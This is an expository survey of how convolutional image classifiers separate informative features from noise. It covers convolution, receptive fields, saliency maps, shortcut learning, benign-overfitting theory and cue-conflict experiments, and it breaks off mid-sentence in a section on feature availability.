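# Interpretability of convolutional image classifiers and the separation of informative features from noise

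## How a convolutional classifier works, and what counts as signal and noise

A convolutional neural network (CNN) classifies images using filters, which are small grids of numbers. It slides each filter over the image and passes the results to another layer of filters. After a few or a few dozen such layers, it produces a score for each class, such as bird, dog or lorry. A training procedure adjusts the filters over many labelled photographs until the right class tends to get the highest score. CNNs became the dominant approach to image recognition after 2012, when one reached an error rate of 16.4% in the yearly ImageNet contest against 26.1% for the runner-up, as Zeiler and Fergus (2013) recount in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*.

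A trained network of this kind holds millions of numbers, and reading them does not explain why it classified a particular photograph as "bird". Interpretability researchers study whether training makes a network pick out the informative features of an image and ignore noise, whether anyone can trace a single decision back to particular features, and whether engineers can build image models whose decisions a person can follow. In this literature, a feature is any property a classifier could use, either of the input (a pixel, patch, colour, texture or shape) or of the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

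### From pixels to class scores

Convolution applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image where it fits. For example, a grey-scale picture six pixels wide and six high shows a pale bird upright against dark foliage. Every row reads 1, 1, 5, 5, 1, 1, where 1 is leaf and 5 is plumage. A three-by-three filter has −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. At the top left corner of the picture, each weight is multiplied by the pixel under it, and the nine products add up to 3 × (5 − 1) = 12. The filter then moves one pixel at a time, and the calculation is repeated at each position. It fits in four positions across and four down, which produces a four-by-four grid called a feature map. Every row of the map reads 12, 12, −12, −12. The positive values mark where dark turns to pale from left to right. Because the same nine weights apply at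 every position, moving the bird one pixel to the right moves the pattern one position to the right.

Next, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative number with zero, so the rows become 12, 12, 0, 0. Without a non-linear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single larger convolution, and extra layers would add nothing. Max pooling then keeps only the largest number in each two-by-two block, leaving a two-by-two map with 12s on the left and 0s on the right. A second filter with the signs swapped detects the bird's other edge and produces 0s on the left and 12s on the right.

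The class score is a weighted sum of these eight numbers. If each has a weight of 0.1 and we subtract 2 from the sum, the score for "bird" is 4.8 − 2 = 2.8. We fix the score for "no bird" at 0. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total, which gives "bird" a probability of 0.94. For a picture of only leaves, represented by all 1s, both feature maps are zero and the probability of "bird" drops to 0.12.

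Real networks work the same way but have more filters and layers. The network that Zeiler and Fergus studied has five convolutional layers, the first with 96 seven-by-seven filters, followed by fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every number in the layer below. From the second layer on, a filter spans many feature maps, so it can combine a left edge and a right edge into a stripe. To find out what the units respond to, Zeiler and Fergus projected strong activations back to the pixels that had caused them. Layer 2 responded to corners and to edges joined with colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varied poses. The images that most strongly activated one map in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map responded to the grass in the background.

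### How much of the image one unit covers

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines a unit's receptive field as all the elements in earlier layers that may affect its value. With 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time (a stride of 1), each new layer adds one pixel on every side, so the receptive field of a unit after $L$ layers is $2L+1$ pixels wide. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) based their design on this arithmetic in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. Three 3×3 layers cover the same area as one 7×7 layer, but they apply three ReLU steps instead of one and need $27C^2$ weights instead of $49C^2$, where $C$ is the number of feature maps going into and out of each layer.

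Strides and pooling make the field grow faster. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the general formula for a network with a single path from input to output,

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i ,$$

where $k_l$ is the filter width and $s_l$ the stride of layer $l$. A stride of 2 early on doubles what every later layer adds. In most recent CNNs the field of a final unit takes in the whole picture, which means that the receptive field alone rules out almost nothing when someone asks which pixels mattered.

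Pixels near the centre of a unit's receptive field influence it more than pixels at the edge, because they reach it by many more paths through the layers. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that in simplified networks this influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve, whose width grows only with the square root of the number of layers. For twenty layers of equal three-by-three weights, the theoretical field is 41 pixels across, but their formula gives a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels, so nearly all the influence comes from the middle 15 pixels. In the networks they measured, this effective field started small and grew during training.

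### What training changes

Training leaves the architecture alone and changes only the weights. For each labelled image it computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Gradient descent then moves every weight $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w},$$

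where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a final-layer weight on the bird score, the derivative is $(p-y)h$. Here $h$ is the activation that the weight multiplies, $p$ is the predicted probability of "bird", and $y$ is 1 if the picture shows a bird and 0 if not. In the example, $p$ is 0.94 and $h$ is 12, so the derivative is about −0.69, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.107. The chain rule carries the same calculation back through pooling and ReLU to the filters themselves, a procedure known as backpropagation.

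The term $(p-y)h$ does not depend on whether $h$ has to do with birds. Suppose a third filter responds to leaf texture. Every photograph of a bird among leaves raises its weight, and every photograph of leaves without a bird lowers it. If leaves are as common without birds as with them, these changes tend to cancel over many images. If the bird photographs have leaves and most of the others do not, the weight keeps growing. A CNN can separate signal from noise only through the sum of such changes over many training steps. Simonyan and Zisserman trained for 370,000 steps, each on a batch of 256 images.

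Two data sets and three families of network recur in the experiments. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. VGG, designed by Simonyan and Zisserman, is a plain stack of 16 or 19 weight layers, with three-by-three filters in the convolutional layers. Inception, whose first version was GoogLeNet, runs filters of several sizes in parallel. ResNet adds skip connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, which makes networks of 50 or 150 layers trainable.

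### Signal, and what goes by the name of noise

Signal is the part of the input that carries information about the class, and noise is the rest. Suppose that leaves are equally common in pictures with and without birds. The plumage is then signal. The grain of the camera sensor is random noise, which varies independently from pixel to pixel. The shadow of a branch that falls across both bird and leaves is a distractor, which is structured noise that overlaps the signal. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) explains why the difference between these two kinds of noise matters. A filter with suitable weights can cancel a distractor, as the edge filter above cancels any uniform darkening because its weights sum to zero. Independent noise has no structure to cancel, so only averaging reduces it.

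A suppressor variable is an input that has no statistical link to the class but still improves the prediction, because the model can use it to subtract noise from another input. For example, a patch of leaves beside a bird can be a suppressor. It does not help to tell whether a bird is present, but it shows how strong the light is, so the model can correct its reading of the plumage. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists lighting, weather and objects that block the view as possible suppressors in image classification. It also gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then needs the patient's age, although age alone does not predict the disease.

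Suppressors are easily confused with shortcut features, which do correlate with the class and predict the label in the training data, but are not what the designers intended the model to use. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give the example of a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class. A model that relies on the watermark will fail on pictures without it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, rank features in four levels by how well they generalise. Uninformative features do not even fit the training data. Overfitting features fit it but fail on new images from the same source, as happens when a network memorises the noise in individual pictures. Shortcut features also work on new images from the same source, but fail on data that differ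 systematically, such as pictures of cows on a beach when the network has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them. Intended features work on all of these data. An ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training set, therefore cannot distinguish shortcut features from intended ones.

The scale depends on what the designers intended, which is hard to formalize. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. It argues that identifying a shortcut requires comparing two features, whereas core and noise features can each be defined on their own.

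Whether the foliage behind a bird is noise depends on the data set, and Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, one of them birds, and trained networks on versions with the object removed. These networks classified about 40 to 50% of images correctly from the background alone, where guessing gives 11%. A network trained on images with each object pasted onto a background from a random class got only about 15% on backgrounds alone. The same sort of scenery was therefore signal in the first training set and noise in the second. By the definitions used here, a shortcut such as a predictive background is signal even if it is unwelcome, so a network that uses it has not failed to filter out noise.

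### Averaging, the simplest filter against noise

Suppose nine neighbouring pixels on the bird's breast share the true brightness $s$, and each has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A three-by-three filter with every weight equal to 1/9 returns their mean, which leaves the signal unchanged. The variances of the nine noise terms add up to $9\sigma^2$, and dividing the sum by nine divides its variance by 81. This leaves a variance of $\sigma^2/9$, or a standard deviation of $\sigma/3$, so the ratio of signal to noise triples. A second averaging layer reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 19/81 of $\sigma$, about 23%. A plain mean of the 25 pixels now in the receptive field would reduce it to 20%; the two layers leave slightly more noise because they weight the central pixels more heavily.

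Averaging works less well when either assumption fails. At the bird's outline the nine pixels do not share a signal, so averaging blurs the edge that an edge filter needs. If the noise is not independent, averaging removes less of it. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of pixels, 75% of the noise remains, and a shadow that darkens all nine equally is not reduced at all. Kindermans and colleagues point out that the noise also affects whether a filter resembles what it detects. If the noise is independent and equally strong at every pixel, the smallest set of weights that recovers the signal points in the direction of the signal, so the filter resembles it. This resemblance is lost when there is a distractor, because the need to cancel the distractor largely determines the weights.

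### The gradient saliency map

That matters because the best-known way of explaining a single decision is built from weights and derivatives. An attribution method gives each input feature a score for its part in one decision, and a saliency map displays such scores as a heat map over the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the basic form for CNNs. Let $S$ be the score for "bird" and $I_{ijc}$ the value of colour channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The map is

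$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}} \right| .$$

Near the given image, the network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass, as in training, except that the pass continues to the pixels and the weights stay fixed. The derivatives are taken from the raw score rather than the softmax probability, which can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

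Simonyan and colleagues expected the marked pixels to coincide with the object, and tested this by turning the maps into bounding boxes. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, the boxes had an error of 46.4%. The winning system had an error of 29.9%, but it was trained on labelled object positions, while the network behind the maps was trained only on class labels. The maps do contain information about where the object is, although part of the result came from a colour segmentation step that filled in the outlines.

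People want such maps partly for debugging. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but poorly on those from new hospitals, because it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan. A map that highlighted the token would have revealed this. Another purpose is to build trust. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a radiologist would more readily accept a cancer diagnosis based on the patch of tissue they had picked out themselves. Scientists also hope to use the maps to find unknown associations in the data. It is less clear whether a score per pixel can serve any of these purposes. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) objects that a pixel's meaning is entangled with that of other pixels, changes with brightness and contrast, and is far from any concept like "labrador".

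### Why the three questions are separate

A CNN can evidently carry all the noise in an image through its layers and keep it from affecting the classification only at the last step. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) describes a CNN in which every layer has an exact inverse, so the input image, including sensor grain, can be recomputed from the activations at any depth before the final projection onto the classes. On ImageNet it had an error of 24.7%, the same as a standard 50-layer ResNet, but it needed 181 million parameters to the ResNet's 26 million. A smaller version with 29 million parameters had an error of 26.7%, so the constraint makes the network somewhat less accurate at a similar size.

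Removing noise also does not make a network explainable. Haufe and colleagues describe a two-input model that completely removes a suppressor from its output by giving it exactly as much weight as the informative input. Anyone who judges importance by the weights will wrongly conclude that the suppressor is as informative as the other input. A model can also be perfectly readable and still rely on the wrong feature, such as when it classifies an image as a bird because it contains leaves.

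## What theory says about learning signal and memorising noise

A convolutional network can fit its training images without learning anything about the classes. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues found that popular convolutional networks easily fit training images with random labels, as Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026) recount in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*. Random labels carry no signal, so the networks must have memorised noise, the accidental details of individual images. Dirksen and colleagues calculate a network size sufficient to fit a given set of images in two classes. This size depends on how the classes lie relative to each other, not on the number of images. They build the network with a purpose-made algorithm, so their result shows that memorisation is possible but does not show when gradient descent does it.

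With correct labels, a network can lower its training loss by learning the signal, memorising the noise, or both. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves which of these happens for a simple kind of artificial image.

### Images made of two patches

Each artificial image consists of two patches of $d$ numbers each. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One patch, picked at random, is $y\mu$, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector, so every image contains the same pattern, with its sign reversed when $y = -1$. The other patch, $\xi$, is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_p$, drawn afresh for each image and orthogonal to $\mu$. The pattern $\mu$ is like a bird's plumage, and $\xi$ is like the foliage next to it, which differs from picture to picture and is unrelated to the label.

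Cao and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as the length of the signal vector divided by the typical length of a noise vector:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma_p\sqrt{d}} .$$

A classifier that relies on $\mu$ makes no mistakes on these images, whatever the SNR. But if $d$ is larger than the number of training images $n$, a classifier can also fit the training set perfectly from the noise patches alone, and its predictions on new images are then no better than chance.

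The network has $m$ filters for each class. Each filter is as wide as a patch and is applied to both patches. The score is the average response of the filters for class +1 minus that of the filters for class −1, and training changes only the filters. Cao and colleagues replace ReLU with $\sigma(z) = \max(0,z)^q$, where $q > 2$, which is zero for negative inputs and curves upwards for positive ones.

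Gradient descent moves a filter only along the patches it has been applied to. After any number of training steps, a filter $w$ for class $j$ is therefore its random starting value plus a multiple of the signal and a multiple of each training image's noise:

$$w = w_0 + j\,\gamma\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2} .$$

This is the signal-noise decomposition. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and $\rho_i$ measures how much of the noise in image $i$ it has memorised. Both start at zero. We can't write down such a decomposition for a classifier trained on photographs, because $\mu$ is unknown.

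### Why the faster of the two wins

Each training step changes the coefficients as follows, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ is the probability that the network currently gives to the wrong label for image $i$:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma + \frac{\eta}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\sigma'(\langle w, y_i\mu\rangle)\,\|\mu\|^2, \qquad
\rho_i \leftarrow \rho_i + \frac{\eta}{nm}\,g_i\,\sigma'(\langle w,\xi_i\rangle)\,\|\xi_i\|^2 .$$

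The second rule holds for images of the filter's own class. For images of the other class, $\rho_i$ falls until the filter no longer responds to their noise.

All $n$ images contain $\mu$ and add to $\gamma$, whereas only image $i$ adds to $\rho_i$. But if the SNR is low, the noise vectors are much longer than $\mu$. Random starting weights then respond more strongly to noise than to signal, and the factor $\|\xi_i\|^2$ makes each step along the noise larger. The activation function widens any gap between these responses, because its slope grows with the response.

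For example, let $q = 3$, and let the signal have length 1 and the noise length 10, so that the SNR is 0.1. Suppose a filter initially gives a response of 0.01 to the signal and 0.1 to the noise in one training image. Early in training, $g_i$ is about one half for every image, so we can treat it as a constant. Up to constant factors, the response $a$ to the signal then grows at the rate $a^2$, and the response $b$ to the noise grows at the rate $100\,b^2/n$. The signal response takes 99 units of time to reach 1. The noise response takes $0.09\,n$ units, which is 9 for 100 images, 90 for 1,000 and 9,000 for 100,000. The noise response therefore reaches 1 much sooner than the signal response with 100 images, slightly sooner with 1,000 and much later with 100,000.

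Once either response is large enough, the network classifies the training images correctly and confidently. The factor $g_i$ then shrinks towards zero, and the slower coefficient stays roughly where it was. Cao and colleagues prove that the gap from this first stage persists while the training loss becomes arbitrarily small.

For general $q$, the network takes about $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ times as long to learn the noise as to learn the signal, and this product appears in both of Cao and colleagues' theorems. If it is large, at least one filter for each class learns the signal, the noise coefficients stay close to zero, and the test loss is small, which they call benign overfitting. If it is small, the network memorises the noise and hardly learns the signal, and its test loss stays above a constant, which they call harmful overfitting. The training loss approaches zero in both cases, so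 it cannot be used to distinguish them.

In the example, $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^3$ is 0.1 for 100 images, 1 for 1,000 and 100 for 100,000. If the SNR were halved, keeping this product the same would take eight times as many images. These figures leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the theorem's condition on the dimension $d$, so they show how the boundary scales but not how many images a real network needs.

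### Ordinary ReLU and wrong labels

Practical networks use ordinary ReLU, whose slope is 1 for every positive input, so a larger response no longer grows faster. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* that a filter's signal and noise coefficients grow together. Throughout training, the signal coefficient $\gamma$ stays at about $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ times the sum of the filter's positive noise coefficients. A ReLU network in this model always memorises noise, and it generalises well only if that noise does not disturb its predictions on new images.

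It disturbs them less than one might expect, because in high dimensions the noise in a new image is almost orthogonal to the noise in any training image. When the noise coefficients are of order 1, they add up to about $n$, so the filter's response to the signal is about $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. Its response to fresh noise is a sum of $n$ small terms with random signs, which comes to about $\sqrt{n/d}$. The signal prevails if the first number is well above the second. Squaring their ratio gives

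$$n\,d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4 = \frac{n\|\mu\|^4}{\sigma_p^4\,d},$$

which is the quantity in the theorem of Kou and colleagues. With patches of 10,000 numbers, 100 images and an SNR of 0.1, it equals 100, whereas the corresponding quantity for $q = 3$ was 0.1. Constants and side conditions aside, the choice of activation function alone can put the same data on the other side of the boundary.

Kou and colleagues also consider the case where a small fraction $p$ of the training and test labels are flipped, so even a perfect classifier has a test error of $p$. The network can fit a mislabelled training image only through its noise, since the signal points to the other class, and it does this well enough that the training loss still goes to zero. If $n\,d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4$ is large enough, the test error is nevertheless close to $p$, and if it is too small, the error is at least $p + 0.1$. The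 network can still learn the signal because the loss falls at about the same rate for every training image, so the correctly labelled majority influences the updates more than the few mislabelled images do.

One simulation used 20 training images, patches of 100 numbers and an SNR of 0.5, with one label in ten flipped. The training loss went to zero and the test error fell to 0.1, the best possible value. "Benign overfitting" describes this case better than it does the one Cao and colleagues studied, in which the successful network hardly memorised anything.

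In both models a linear classifier could separate the classes, so a CNN was not needed. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023), the label depends on whether two properties agree. The signal patch is $\pm(a+b)$ in one class and $\pm(a-b)$ in the other, where $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal vectors. For example, the first class might contain birds whose wings and tail are both pale or both dark, and the second class birds with one pale and the other dark. An image and its negative are equally likely and have the same label, but a linear score changes sign between them, so any linear classifier gets exactly half of the images right.

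A two-layer ReLU network can use separate filters for $a+b$ and $-a-b$. Meng and colleagues proved that it learns this task under the same condition on $n\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma_p^4 d)$ as the simpler task, as long as the angle between $a+b$ and $a-b$ is more than 60 degrees. At smaller angles, the signals of the two classes are more alike, and the proof requires stricter assumptions and leaves a gap between the conditions for success and failure. In simulations at an angle of about 37 degrees, test accuracy still followed the same ratio closely.

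### Flipping labels during training

These thresholds apply to plain gradient descent, and a different training procedure can move them. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) studied a simple modification that flips each label with a small probability at every training step, independently of earlier steps. An image with the wrong label at one step will therefore usually have the right one at the next, whereas wrong labels are permanent in the model of Kou and colleagues.

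They use the network of Cao and colleagues with $q = 2$ and assume that the SNR is below about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Plain gradient descent then brings the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, but the network misclassifies at least 24% of new images, compared with 50% for guessing. With random flips the training loss never gets close to zero, yet the test error is at most $2\exp(-Cd/n^2)$ for some constant $C$, which is close to zero when $d$ is much larger than $n^2$.

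At first the noise still grows faster than the signal, as it does without flips. If memorised noise has raised the predicted probability of an image's training label to 95%, an ordinary step strengthens that noise in proportion to the remaining 0.05. When the label is flipped, the step weakens it in proportion to 0.95, because the network gives the flipped label a probability of only 5%. One flipped step undoes about nineteen ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues prove that the noise coefficients therefore stop growing and fluctuate within a fixed range.

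The signal coefficient is a sum over all images, most of which have the correct label at any given step, so the flips largely average out. In plain training the signal stops growing because memorised noise has already made the loss negligible. With label flips the loss never becomes negligible, and the signal keeps growing exponentially until it dominates the predictions. In Huang and colleagues' comparison at matched settings, label-noise training needs about $1/(n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2)$ times as many steps to reach a low test error as plain training needs to fit the training set.

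They also tried the method on photographs. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 from each class, and added noise to the high-frequency components, which hold the fine detail. They then trained a VGG-16 network from scratch for 5,000 passes over the data, either with plain gradient descent or with each label having a 20% chance of being flipped at each step. The network trained with flips had higher test accuracy at every noise level, and the difference grew as the noise got stronger. This agrees with the theorem, although the theorem does not cover a 16-layer network. The experiment is also far from normal practice, because it used a sixtieth of the data set and computed every step from all 1,000 images at once. It compared label flips only with plain gradient descent, so it does not show that they work better than the other methods practitioners use to limit memorisation.

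One such method is sharpness-aware minimisation. Before each step, it moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. An earlier analysis of the two-patch model showed that the method prevents noise memorisation early in training. Sharpness-aware minimisation needs two forward and backward passes per step, while label flipping needs one. The earlier proof also requires the signal vector to have at least a certain length, which Huang and colleagues' proof for label flipping does not. This difference in the proofs' assumptions does not mean that label flipping gives more accurate networks.

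### Adding noise to the gradients

Another way to disturb memorisation is to add random noise to the gradient. Engineers do this for differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can influence the model. In *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a case in the two-patch model where the added noise also improves accuracy. Their activation function is a power $q \geq 3$ for small inputs and linear for large ones. If $1/\mathrm{SNR}$ lies between roughly $n^{1/q}$ and $\sqrt{n}$, plain gradient descent fits the training data but has a test error of at least 0.11, while gradient descent with added noise can reach a low test error if training stops early enough.

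Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, reached a less favourable conclusion for nearly the same model. In their analysis, private training needs a higher SNR than ordinary training to learn the signal. Private training also memorises noise when ordinary training does, provided that the privacy budget $\varepsilon$ is at least $\mathrm{SNR}^{1-q}/n$. A larger budget means weaker protection and less added noise, so this second result covers only cases where the added noise is limited.

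The two papers do not strictly contradict each other. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose a task and settings in which added noise helps, and they rely on early stopping and a different activation function. Together, the results suggest that gradient noise is a less dependable remedy than label flipping. This fits the mechanism, since a label flip counteracts memorisation most strongly on the images the network has memorised best, while Gaussian gradient noise does not depend on what the network has memorised.

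### When memorised noise is useful

In all of these models, memorised noise is at best harmless. In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Xu and Chen (2025) object that large networks rarely overfit in the harmful way the theory predicts, and that in earlier experiments memorising unusual training examples even helped networks classify other unusual examples. They attribute this mismatch between theory and experience to the assumption that noise has the same distribution in every class.

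Xu and Chen let the noise vary in different directions in different classes. The noise still averages zero, so no fixed pattern identifies the class. But if pictures of birds differ from one another mainly in their stripes, and pictures of dogs mainly in their curls, a filter that has memorised one bird's stripes will respond more to another bird than to a dog. Xu and Chen prove that a ReLU network can use this to classify atypical images correctly even if the ordinary signal is weak. The error bound for these images shrinks as the correlation between noise vectors within a class increases relative to the correlation between classes.

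The bound also depends on class sizes, and it gets worse for one class when the others have more training images. Xu and Chen think this explains an earlier finding that removing majority-group examples can reduce the error on a minority group. However, a higher upper bound does not prove that the error itself is higher.

If signal is whatever carries information about the class, this class-dependent variation is signal, even though Xu and Chen call it noise. Their result shows that a network can learn information that is absent from the average image of a class, and can do so by what looks like memorising individual images. It does not show that truly uninformative noise is any less harmful.

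Memorised noise can also carry over from one task to another. Many image classifiers start from filters trained on a different data set. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, model this with two tasks whose signals share one component and each have another specific to the task. The second network inherits a fraction of its filters from the first and starts the rest at random. If the shared component is strong, the inherited filters already respond to it, and the second network needs less data. The benefit is larger when the first task has more images and less noise.

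If the shared component is very weak, the inherited filters can make the second network worse than one trained from scratch, even when the first task's data set is large and clean. Training on the first task gives these filters large weights, most of which are useless for the second. They add little to the weak shared signal but amplify the noise in the new images.

### How far the proofs reach

The most important simplification in these models is how they treat noise. Cao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues put signal and noise in separate patches and make them orthogonal, so a filter that points along $\mu$ has zero response to the noise. Kou and colleagues drop the orthogonality, but each entry of their noise vector is still independent of the others, and the noise never lies on top of the signal. None of these models contains a distractor, such as a shadow across a bird, so they describe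 how networks come to ignore noise only in the easiest case.

The vector $\mu$ can also be any fixed pattern that accompanies the label, so the theorems' guarantees of low test error apply to shortcut features as well as intended ones.

The conditions on the dimension are far from realistic. For $q = 3$, Cao and colleagues require $d$ to be at least of order $m^4n^4$. With 1,000 training images and a single filter per class, that is $10^{12}$ numbers per patch, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Kou and colleagues need only about $n^2$, or a million. Simulations suggest that the conditions are stricter than necessary. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, $n^2$ was 40,000 and $d$ only 2,000. Plain gradient descent still memorised noise and did poorly on new data, while label flipping steadily improved test accuracy, as the theorems describe.

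For deeper networks, the proofs cover special cases. Zhu (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training*, proves that deep ReLU networks can fit well-separated training data almost perfectly and still reach the lowest possible test error. The proof applies to lazy training, in which a very wide network fits the data while each weight hardly moves from its random starting value. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model on top of fixed random features, so the result does little to explain how filters come to respond to plumage, the process that the signal-noise decomposition follows. Meng and colleagues mention a result by Chatterji and Long, but it covers only deep networks without any non-linear step.

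Cao and colleagues, Kou and colleagues, and Meng and colleagues all leave deep networks to future work. Huang and colleagues simulated a network with one more layer and found that label flipping again strengthened the signal and improved test accuracy, but they do not prove this.

Extra layers are hard to analyse this way because the decomposition depends on fixed inputs. A first-layer filter always receives the same $\mu$ and $\xi_i$, so two kinds of coefficient describe everything it has learned. The second layer receives the first layer's output, which changes at every training step, so what counts as signal for the second layer depends on what the first has learned so far. The size of the first layer's updates also depends on the second layer.

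Additional layers are also unnecessary for the two-patch images, since a single filter can match the whole signal. Depth should matter for hierarchical data, in which edges form stripes, stripes form wings, and wings in many positions belong to birds. In such data, no single vector of pixels plays the role of $\mu$, and the theorems for two-patch images do not apply. A low SNR at the level of edges could prevent the network from learning any of the higher-level features. The theorems also cannot explain why deeper networks relied more on shortcut features in controlled experiments, because the two-patch model has only one signal vector, so a network cannot favour one signal over another.

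## Controlled experiments on which features a network prefers

A photograph of a bird usually contains several features that indicate its class, such as the bird's outline, plumage colour and feather pattern. To find out which of these a network has learned to use, researchers run cue-conflict experiments, in which they test it on images whose features indicate different classes. Suppose a blue circle marks one class in the training images and a plus sign marks another. If the network then receives an image with both, its answer shows which one it relies on.

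### Ten features and 45 pairs

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, built a controlled experiment from ten simple features on a black background: three shapes (a triangle, a square and a plus sign), four circles in different colours, and three textures (banded, blocky and wavy). Each of the 45 possible pairs of features formed one class. They divided the classes into nine data sets of five so that each feature appeared in exactly one class per data set. Either feature in a pair was therefore enough to identify the class within its data set.

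The researchers trained an 18-layer ResNet on each data set, using 300 images per class. They then tested it on images of all 45 pairs, most of which combined features from two different classes. A feature's preference score is the share of test images containing that feature that the network assigned to the feature's class, averaged over all nine data sets and five training runs.

The number of pixels a feature covered strongly affected its score. Wolff and Wolff sorted the features into a large, a medium and a small group, each with at least one shape, one colour and one texture. The large features had the highest scores and the small ones the lowest. When the large and small features swapped sizes, the ranking reversed. At equal size, the network showed no strong preference for colour, shape or texture. The effect of size fits the theory of the two-patch model. A feature that covers more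 pixels is a longer vector, and in the model the signal coefficient grows in proportion to the squared length of the signal vector.

Wolff and Wolff then kept the pixel counts fixed and changed the blue circle in other ways. Its score fell roughly linearly as its hue varied more from image to image. Shifting the blue towards the green of another circle lowered the scores of both circles, because each became a less reliable sign of its class. The blue circle's score also fell when it was missing from some training images of its class.

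They summarise these results in a formula:

$$\text{preference} = \text{signal (pixel count)} - \text{noise (deviation + overlap + predictivity)} .$$

Deviation is the variation in hue, and predictivity is how often the feature appears in its class. Predictivity has the wrong sign in the formula, because lower predictivity lowered the score. The formula has no units or coefficients, so it can't be used to calculate how many extra pixels would offset a given variation in hue. Wolff and Wolff also changed one factor at a time, so they did not test whether the effects are additive. Their experiments establish the direction of each effect for a ResNet-18 on these images, but they don't provide an equation for predicting which feature the network would prefer in a new pair.

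A network can rely on a small, consistent feature more than a larger one that varies. In 2019 Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to each training image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at a position that depended on the digit. The trained network's accuracy on digits without the pixel was 13%, barely better than guessing. A digit covers many more pixels, but its form varies from one writer to the next, while the added pixel is always in the same place for a given digit.

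Wolff and Wolff reproduced this result and then reduced the variation among digits by training only on those close to their class average. The closer the digits were to the average, the better the network recognised digits without the pixel, and the worse it did on the pixel alone. At intermediate levels of variation, it classified images with both features accurately but did poorly on images with only one, so removing one feature at a time would have made each look indispensable.

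### Simplicity bias and availability

Some features are also harder to extract than others. In 2020, Shah and colleagues gave the name "simplicity bias" to the tendency of networks to learn a simple decision boundary before a more complex but more robust one. In the same year, Hermann and Lampinen found cases where a network relied on a feature linearly related to the label, even though a non-linearly related feature predicted the label better.

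*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, and it includes any factor that makes the network use the feature more than its predictivity would justify.

To vary the two independently, they generated artificial data from two numbers, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$. Both tend to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The sign of the core feature gives the right label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut feature does so at most as often. The network never receives these numbers directly. Its input is a vector of 100 numbers,

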